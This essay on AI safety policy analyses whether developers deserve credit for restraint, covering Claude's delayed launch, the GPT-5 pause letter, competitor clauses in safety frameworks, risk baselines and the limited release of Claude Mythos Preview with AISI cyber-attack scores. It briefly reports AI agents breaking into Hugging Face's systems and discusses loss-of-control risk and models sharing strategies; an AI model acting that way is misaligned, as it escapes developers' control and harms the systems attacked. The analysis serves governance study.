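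OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. *Core Views* explains that Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, which means Anthropic judged the release by its marginal risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that holding Claude back was probably right, although the choice was not clear-cut. In later interviews he described it as commercially expensive and suggested it probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Giving up that much money would normally be good evidence of additionality, since companies rarely do so for show, but in the summer of 2022 Anthropic may have expected to lose far less. The size of the loss became clear only after ChatGPT's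 success, which surprised even OpenAI.

Anthropic delayed Claude for longer than it can have delayed the race. It held Claude back for about six and a half months if the model was ready at the end of August 2022, or nine and a half if it was ready at the end of May. The race had begun by the end of November, so holding Claude back after that did not postpone it. The decision therefore delayed the race by at most three months in the first case and six in the second.

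Even that estimate assumes Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. Meta had opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the American public in August 2022, and Character.AI had opened its own in September, but neither started a race. Claude might have been more impressive than either, but Anthropic was small and little known, and it might have limited access at first. If Claude's release had a 50 percent chance of starting the race, the expected delay falls to one and a half to three months.

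Claude also did not stay secret while Anthropic withheld it. Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had reached OpenAI and contributed to its decision to launch ChatGPT quickly. In one hypothetical case, OpenAI would have waited until the end of January 2023 if Anthropic had never built a chatbot. The January date is invented, and the August date assumes that Claude's release would have started the race at once.

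| Anthropic's choice | Start of the race |
| --- | --- |
| Build Claude and release it | End of August 2022 |
| Build Claude and withhold it | End of November 2022 |
| Never build Claude | End of January 2023 |

Withholding Claude gained three months compared with releasing it, but building and withholding it lost two months compared with never building it. Anthropic's claim uses the first comparison, which is the right one for judging the decision not to release. Judging the company's whole effect on the race requires the second.

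The value of those months also depends on who could use them. Anthropic had a working chatbot to study, and in December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Few people outside the company could benefit from the extra time, because governments, schools and other companies didn't know about the delay and had no reason to start preparing. OpenAI's public announcement of GPT-2 had warned outsiders but also given them something to copy, and Anthropic avoided some of that imitation by staying silent.

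### GPT-5 and the pause letter

Eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly.

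An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023, "We are not and won't for some time." In May, he told a US Senate committee that OpenAI had no plans to start training it in the next six months.

Altman criticised the letter and did not claim to be complying with it, but on the narrow question of GPT-5, OpenAI did what the signatories had asked. A six-month pause beginning on 22 March would have ended on 22 September. By Altman's account to the Senate, OpenAI had no plan to begin training GPT-5 before mid-November, almost two months later. It could therefore have signed the letter and observed the pause without stopping anything.

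If OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 during the pause, a promise not to train it would earn no credit under offset rules, just as the owner of a coal plant earns none for closing it on the date already planned. Here *q* is the probability that OpenAI would have trained GPT-5 during the pause without the promise. If *q* was zero, the pause would have removed no risk, however dangerous the model might have been. Outsiders would have seen the same thing whether *q* was zero or 0.9.

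A longer pause could still have earned some credit. Suppose OpenAI had planned to start training on 1 December 2023 and had agreed to wait until 1 April 2024. The first eight months or so would match its existing plan, and only the last four would be additional. The same pause could be additional for one company and not for another. Google announced in May 2023 that its Gemini model was in training. If Gemini was going to be more powerful than GPT-4, a pause would have forced Google to stop work already under way.

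Very little evidence of OpenAI's plan was public before Altman spoke. The company had not published a training schedule. Its past releases were a poor basis for a forecast because the intervals between them varied. GPT-3 had come out about 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3. Rumours also circulated, including a widely shared post in March 2023 by a startup founder who had heard that GPT-5 would finish training that December.

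Later events fit Altman's account fairly well. In November 2023 he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, and in May 2024 the company said it had recently begun training its next frontier model. It released GPT-5 in August 2025. However, OpenAI decides which of its models to call GPT-5. Altman acknowledged in April 2023 that the company was doing other work on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues, and it released an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo, that November. A useful pledge would therefore have to limit computing power or capabilities, since a company can keep a promise about a product name while its models continue to improve.

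### The developer's own plan as the baseline

In each case, the baseline was an internal plan that outsiders learned about from the company itself. OpenAI gave its reasons for withholding GPT-2 on the day it did so, but didn't publish a staged release schedule until May. Anthropic explained its decision to hold back Claude months later, after ChatGPT had made that decision look costly. Altman described OpenAI's plans three weeks after the letter had made them a subject of public debate.

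Anthropic's explanation may be true even though it came late. The Atlantic's report supports the company's claim that it had a chatbot in 2022, but can't confirm why the company withheld it. A company might keep a chatbot private because of safety concerns, a shortage of chips, doubts about whether anyone would pay for it, or all three. If a chip shortage would have kept Claude private until December anyway, safety concerns added no delay up to that point.

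Anthropic sells its models partly on its reputation for safety, so it benefits if people believe that it gave up a lead. Altman's statement went against OpenAI's interest in getting credit, because he admitted that the company would have given up nothing by pausing. That makes the statement somewhat more believable, but it also helped him present the letter as badly informed.

Outsiders also hear only about the models that companies choose to discuss. A developer might shelve five models because they were disappointing and one because it was dangerous, then describe only the last. The public could not estimate how often that developer's models go unreleased for ordinary reasons, which an assessor needs to know to estimate *q*.

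The Clean Development Mechanism had a rule for a similar problem. For projects that started after August 2008, developers generally had to notify the UN and the host country within six months of the start date that they intended to seek credits. This stopped them from building a wind farm for other reasons and claiming years later that credits had been essential. The notice showed that a developer had considered credits by the deadline, but not that the project depended on them.

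An AI developer could deposit a dated plan with an auditor before it knows whether it will hold a model back. The plan would list the intended training and release dates, the chips reserved, any customer contracts and the developer's estimate of the chance of release. The developer could still inflate the plan, so signed contracts should count for more than forecasts. A company that interrupts a training run, as OpenAI did in 2026, provides stronger evidence than one that announces it will not start one.

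The auditor could also compare a company's past release forecasts with what it did. Suppose a company gave each of ten models an 80 percent chance of release, then released three and dropped seven for commercial reasons. If it withholds an eleventh and claims that model also had an 80 percent chance of release, the auditor has good reason to use a figure closer to 30 percent. No developer has published such a record, and building one from only the most capable models would take years because each company produces few of them.

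## Safety frameworks that measure risk against competitors

A written policy can state a baseline in advance, unlike the internal plans behind GPT-2, Claude and GPT-5. Since 2023, most leading AI developers have published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists as a usual element a commitment to halt development if a model becomes dangerous before the right safeguards are ready.

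Several frameworks also let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has already done something similar with less protection. These clauses apply the logic of a safety credit in reverse. A company has less reason to hold back if a rival's model is already available, because holding back then achieves little.

### The competitor clauses

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, counted 13 published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them directly or indirectly measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

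The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025. The 2023 version had no such clause. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards against that type of danger, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms what the other developer has done
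- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- shares information to support that claim

The requirement to stay above the competitor prevents a spiral in which each company undercuts the last, but it still allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 10 on some scale, and a fourth launches a similar model with a score of 4. Each of the three could fall to 5 and still be more protective than the fourth. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as strengthening requirements, but Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause within days.

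Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

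Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made the company's adoption of some safeguards depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025 but may still reduce a model's protection against theft if public models with similar capabilities are less secure.

Meta's February 2025 framework calls a model "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model, so the rating depends partly on what competitors have released. Suppose two companies each release a model that could give a terrorist group the same missing skill. The group could use either one, so neither model is critical under this definition, even though the attack would be impossible if neither company had released its model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

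| Framework | What the competitor has done | What the company may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but keep them above the competitor's |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Passed a danger threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while calling for regulation |
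| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Released a similar model with weaker security | Reduce protection against theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | Released a model that makes the same attack possible | Treat its own model as below the critical level |

Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks are worded less specifically. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon compares its models with public research and tools such as internet search, and those tools might include other AI models.

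OpenAI's clause may change. In August 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the existing thresholds to the Astra model. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but the company does not appear to have published the finished rewrite by then.

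Safety measures use resources, which gives companies a reason to want such a clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A competitor without similar monitoring can use that computing power to serve customers or develop its next model.

### Anthropic's case for dropping the unilateral pause

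Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, and to hold back from training or releasing them if it couldn't. The 2024 clause qualified this commitment, and version 3.0 of the policy ended it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Society cares about the total risk from all developers. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The world could end up less safe than if no one had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

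The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help an expert team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably require security that can withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't.

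In the credit formula's terms, Anthropic is warning that the displacement rate for a pause could exceed 100 percent, which is possible only under specific conditions. If a pause removes 10 units of expected harm from Anthropic's models, half of the use moves to a competitor, and the competitor's models cause the same harm per use, they add 5 units and the rate is 50 percent. For the pause to increase total harm, the competitor's models would have to be more than twice as harmful per use as Anthropic's. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much use would move or how the models would compare in harm per use.

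The formula doesn't include the loss of safety research, because that is a lost benefit rather than a risk that others add. How much would be lost depends on the type of pause. A company that stops training more capable models can still study the ones it has, and can move computing power to safety work, as the lab in Gan's model does. If it also stops selling its models, it would eventually run short of money for research.

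### Reactions to the change

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments, but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

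That is a fair reading of the earlier text, and it affects how much the change mattered. Ending the commitment removed a lot of expected restraint if a pause under the old rules would have had a 90 percent chance of surviving pressure from competitors, but little if the chance was 20 percent. However, the old wording put the burden on Anthropic to explain why it was abandoning a commitment, while the new wording often makes no commitment that would require such an explanation.

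GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it wouldn't follow. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic's revision would have increased risk in a way that no estimate of the risk from Anthropic's own models would include.

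Other critics were less forgiving. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitments in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including the delay of its Mythos model. Amodei was in effect claiming safety credit for these choices. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were large, but thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

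Anthropic can still pause whenever it wants to, and it added a sentence saying so in April after readers asked for clarification (Anthropic, 2026). A voluntary pause might be easier to credit than a promised one, since a company that acts without being required to has a stronger claim to additionality. However, competitors and governments can't plan around a pause that may never happen.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

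An appendix to the policy lists the cases in which Anthropic still promises to delay, which involve only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because of automated research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

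| Situation with a highly capable model | Promise to delay |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Yes, until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
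| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No |
| Unclear evidence about competitors | No |

Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in the last two cases. It promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive for Anthropic to implement, but it does not commit to delaying a model while it does so.

These promises cover roughly the situations in which restraint would earn the most credit. When Anthropic has a clear lead, no equivalent model is about to arrive, so *H*, the harm that going ahead would add, is high. When all the close competitors have strong safeguards, customers who switch to them add little risk, so the displacement rate is low. If even one of them lacks strong safeguards, the rate rises and that promise no longer binds Anthropic.

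The promise to delay applies only while Anthropic is in the lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to contain the risk, it can delay for about four months and then continue before the risk is contained. Its lead may rarely be longer than that. Amodei wrote in late 2026 that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

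Uncertainty also favours going ahead, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence. The opposite rule would require a delay unless Anthropic had strong evidence that a competitor was close and careless. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic could lack strong evidence in most cases, and the choice of rule would then decide whether it delays.

Anthropic may already have had to apply part of the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article based on a Financial Times report, says that the company activated part of the policy in November, shortly before its planned stock market listing. This does not establish that the policy required Anthropic to delay.

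### Separate accounts in the Risk Reports

Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each way its models could cause a catastrophe, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and defends its own decision partly by pointing to other developers, it has to add four things:

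- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models or building more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk others have already created. It therefore can't subtract its competitors' risk from its own and publish only the difference. This resembles the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's separation between inventories and avoided emissions. Anthropic can still go ahead when the absolute risk is high, as long as it explains the decision.

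The policy's definition of marginal risk refers to risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. A strict reading would let Anthropic count only the risks from models that competitors would have launched regardless of what Anthropic did. If a competitor launched a model early because Anthropic had announced one, the risk from the early launch would have been avoidable, and Anthropic could not use it as an excuse. The policy doesn't explain how to tell which launches Anthropic influenced.

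When the comparison with competitors plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and one designated officer decide. The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In other cases, the comparison may get no outside review unless the Trust asks for one or Anthropic arranges it voluntarily.

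Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its main argument about misaligned models in absolute terms. For example, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known faults is low. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. A company needs to compare its risk with that of its competitors only when the absolute risk is too high to defend.

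### Checking a competitor's model

To use a competitor clause, a company has to show that the other model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explains how to do this.

Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could not yet tell whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. A company assessing a competitor's model may have only a press release and test scores that aren't comparable with its own. Companies tend to advertise their models' capabilities, so a company that relies on public claims will probably overestimate the danger of competitors' models and lower its own safeguards too readily.

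Safeguards are harder to see than capabilities. A company may keep them secret so that attackers can't study them, and some, such as checks before release, leave no trace in a model's answers. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. An outsider who finds none of the familiar safeguards may wrongly conclude that the model has none. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, which could reduce such errors.

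If a company has an 80 percent chance of being right on each of the three points, it has only a 51 percent chance of being right on all of them, assuming the chances are independent. It also benefits financially from concluding that a competitor is careless, so its mistakes will probably lean toward that conclusion.

An AI company claiming credit for restraint would instead want to show that its competitors were far behind or very careful, because either would make its restraint look more valuable. An assessor could therefore compare the company's credit claims with its use of competitor clauses. If the company describes the same competitors as harmless when claiming credit but dangerous when justifying weaker safeguards, at least one of those descriptions must be wrong.

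### When lower safeguards leave total risk unchanged

Even a correct assessment of the competitor doesn't settle the matter. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold if weaker safeguards are to make no difference:

- The people who want to misuse a model know that the competitor's model would help them.
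- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. In an invented example, 100 people want help with an attack, but only 30 know that an obscure model would provide it. A well-known company then removes its own safeguards on the grounds that the help is already available. If the other 70 use only the well-known model, the number of people who can get help rises from 30 to 100.

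Two models used together can also enable an attack that neither could support alone, for example if one is better at planning and the other at writing code. A company can't rule this out by comparing the models one at a time.

The harm from accidents depends more on the number of users. If a model gives bad medical advice to one user in 10,000, a company with 50 million users will harm about 5,000 people. That harm adds to any a competitor has already caused, unless the same users would otherwise have received equally bad advice from the competitor's model. Wider changes that AI causes in workplaces or politics may also grow as more companies release risky models.

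The argument is weakest for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 percent, almost double. The models might also exchange code or strategies, which could raise the chance further.

The same conditions help determine the credit for restraint. If weaker safeguards would add risk even with a careless competitor on the market, keeping strong safeguards or withholding a model must prevent some risk. A company could reasonably claim little credit for withholding a model that helps with one well-known type of attack when a competitor's model is popular, unguarded and just as good. It could claim more for withholding a model whose main danger is loss of control, because a competitor's model doesn't remove that danger.

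### Comparisons under the EU Code of Practice

Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code separates security measures, which protect a model from theft, from safety measures, which prevent harm from the model's use and behaviour. Williams and colleagues read the security provisions as permitting comparison with open models, which anyone can download, but find it unclear whether the safety provisions let a company compare itself with competitors at all.

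Treating the two differently makes sense. Extra protection against a thief achieves little if the thief can download an equally capable model for free. Open models are also easier to assess than closed ones, because a company can download them, measure their capabilities and test whether their safeguards are easy to remove. The developer can't withdraw every copy later, so the comparison stays valid. None of this shows that a company could let millions of its own customers use an equally unsafe model without adding risk.

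The code may also shift attention away from the voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is a separate document for the EU code and a California law, and Anthropic also keeps separate compliance documents. A company's voluntary policy might therefore include a competitor comparison that a regulator would not accept.

### Fixed and moving baselines

In *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguish between two baselines for marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world in which AI models don't exist or aren't yet widely used. A post-AI baseline includes the models already available. A company that compares itself with its competitors uses a post-AI baseline, which changes whenever someone releases a model.

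Suppose the risk of some disaster starts at 1 unit a year, and companies accept any release that raises the current risk by no more than 10 percent. Each new model then raises the risk by the full 10 percent.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the current baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 1.46 | 1.61 | 10% | 61% |
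| 10th | 2.36 | 2.59 | 10% | 159% |

Every company has followed the rule, yet the risk has more than doubled. If the rule had instead capped the total increase over the original baseline at 25 percent, the third release would have broken it. A company can also get around a limit on each release by splitting a large improvement into two smaller ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned of "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare this gradual increase to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. They also describe a faster increase, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

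Anthropic's policy uses both kinds of baseline. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline is fixed, so a competitor's release in 2026 can't make Anthropic's model look less capable. When deciding whether to go ahead, however, Anthropic can consider what competitors offer at the time.

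A limit on total risk needs a fixed baseline, which shows how far the total has risen, but a safety credit needs a current one because it measures the effect of one decision.

### Why individual credits don't add up

Even accurate current baselines cause problems when several companies claim credit at once. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. Each has a 10 percent chance of making its system safe by the time it is built. The first such system determines the outcome, since a safe one would prevent the others from doing harm.

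With three developers, the chance that at least one builds the system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Multiplying by the 90 percent chance that the first one is unsafe gives a risk of 89.28 percent.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
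| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points of risk if the other two continue. If all three then stop and each claims credit for 2.88 points, their credits total 8.64 points, but the risk actually falls by 89.28 points. Each developer could therefore conclude from a marginal analysis that its own contribution was small, even though together they made catastrophe very likely.

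Crediting the developers in the order they stop would make their credits add up to the correct total. The first to stop would get 2.88 points, the next 14.4 and the last 72. But this rewards whoever waits longest. An equal split would give each developer 29.76 points and also match the total, but if only one developer stopped, its share would be ten times the reduction it had achieved.

The sum can also be too high. Suppose an attack that would cause 10 units of harm requires two models from different companies. Withholding either model prevents the attack. If both companies withhold their models, each can claim 10 units, and the register shows 20 units of avoided harm instead of 10.

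The problem almost disappears when the risks are small and independent. If each of three developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a separate accident, the total risk is 2.97 percent and their marginal contributions add up to 2.94 percent. But developers use similar methods, so their failures may not be independent. If the same flaw would cause the same disaster whether one developer or three used the method, each developer's marginal contribution is zero, and so is the sum.

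Courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable. This rule assigns responsibility for harm that has occurred. It doesn't measure how much harm one owner would have prevented by closing a mine.

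In the three-developer example, an agreement that stopped all of them would remove 89.28 points of risk, compared with 2.88 for one developer acting alone. Anthropic similarly argues in its policy that outside bodies should judge the safety of every relevant developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation based on such principles. Mathur describes the proposal as allowing regulators to block the training or release of a model whose risks they considered unacceptable. Under such a limit, a company could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

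## Claude Mythos Preview: how long a limited release keeps a capability scarce

No such legal limit existed in April 2026, when Anthropic had to decide what to do with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. It could find vulnerabilities (software flaws that let attackers in) and write exploits (programs that use those flaws). Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations. About three weeks later, OpenAI was selling a comparable model to the public.

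### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search for flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

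Anthropic limited the release to give defenders a head start. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the most important software repaired first. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

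Anthropic didn't plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In the meantime, it widened access. In June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing's original 50 or so (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved members into a broader programme that lets security professionals apply for different levels of access.

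In the model's system card, which describes its testing and risks, Anthropic attributed the limited release to the large increase in capabilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, which helps the case for additionality. Cost may have been a second motive. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and a model that expensive might have had a small public launch anyway. The limited release also left the risks of internal use in place. Anthropic had been running an early version internally since 24 February, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card in *Claude Mythos Preview*.

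### Scores on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

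| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

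Both networks were easier targets than most real companies. They had no defenders watching, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the first version could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The simulation also doesn't separately measure the skill that worried Anthropic most, creating new exploits. Mythos Preview ranked first on two academic benchmarks for writing exploits, both of which Anthropic supported. GPT-5.5 may therefore have caught up with the first version of Mythos Preview at moving through a weak network but still be behind at creating new exploits.

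### Access without safeguards

Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview and, unlike it, already generally available. But a public model may refuse requests that it would fulfil for testers with special access, so its release doesn't necessarily give attackers every capability that testers measured.

Anthropic used this difference on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Fable 5 the best model then available to the public. Anthropic's restraint now consisted mainly of safeguards on a widely sold product, and it would last only as long as attackers failed to get around them.

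Later scores show how much depends on those safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, reports results on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5.1, available only to vetted users, scored 61.7 percent. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the scores don't reliably show which company is ahead.

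The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, because no developer can enforce them once the weights are public. A limited release can therefore keep a capability scarce at most until an equivalent open-weight model arrives.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In June, the AISI official Andrew Strait had put the lag at 5 to 7 months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). An assessment by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, fits the longer end of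 these estimates, since it found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model 4 months behind can handle tasks about 55 percent as long as the leader's, and one 7 months behind about 36 percent as long.

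Open-weight models caught up with earlier systems in 4 to 7 months. At that pace, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November, counting from 7 April. It could take longer because Mythos Preview was well above AISI's trend, or less time because the gap has been narrowing.

### Evidence of harm

HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions that Google confirmed a case in which real attackers used an exploit developed by AI. One case is little help in estimating *H*, the harm that a public release of Mythos Preview would have added.

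GPT-5.5's launch provides a rough check on *H*. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, says sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. *H* may have been lower than Anthropic feared, but it is also possible that OpenAI's safeguards stopped the worst uses or that attackers needed more time. Victims also don't always know they have been hacked, let alone which model helped.

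In the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Anthropic found and reported these flaws, so the count can't measure how many others attackers would have found by using the model themselves.

### GPT-5.5: response or independent arrival

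OpenAI can hardly have trained GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, because the model was on sale within 23 days. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming. If so, any company building a better general model would have reached similar skills without trying to match Anthropic.

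OpenAI could still have changed the launch date. Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so OpenAI may have heard about it in March and hurried to fill the gap in the market. Internal plans dated before then would be the best evidence. Records of when outside testers first received GPT-5.5 and when OpenAI reserved computing power to serve customers would also help.

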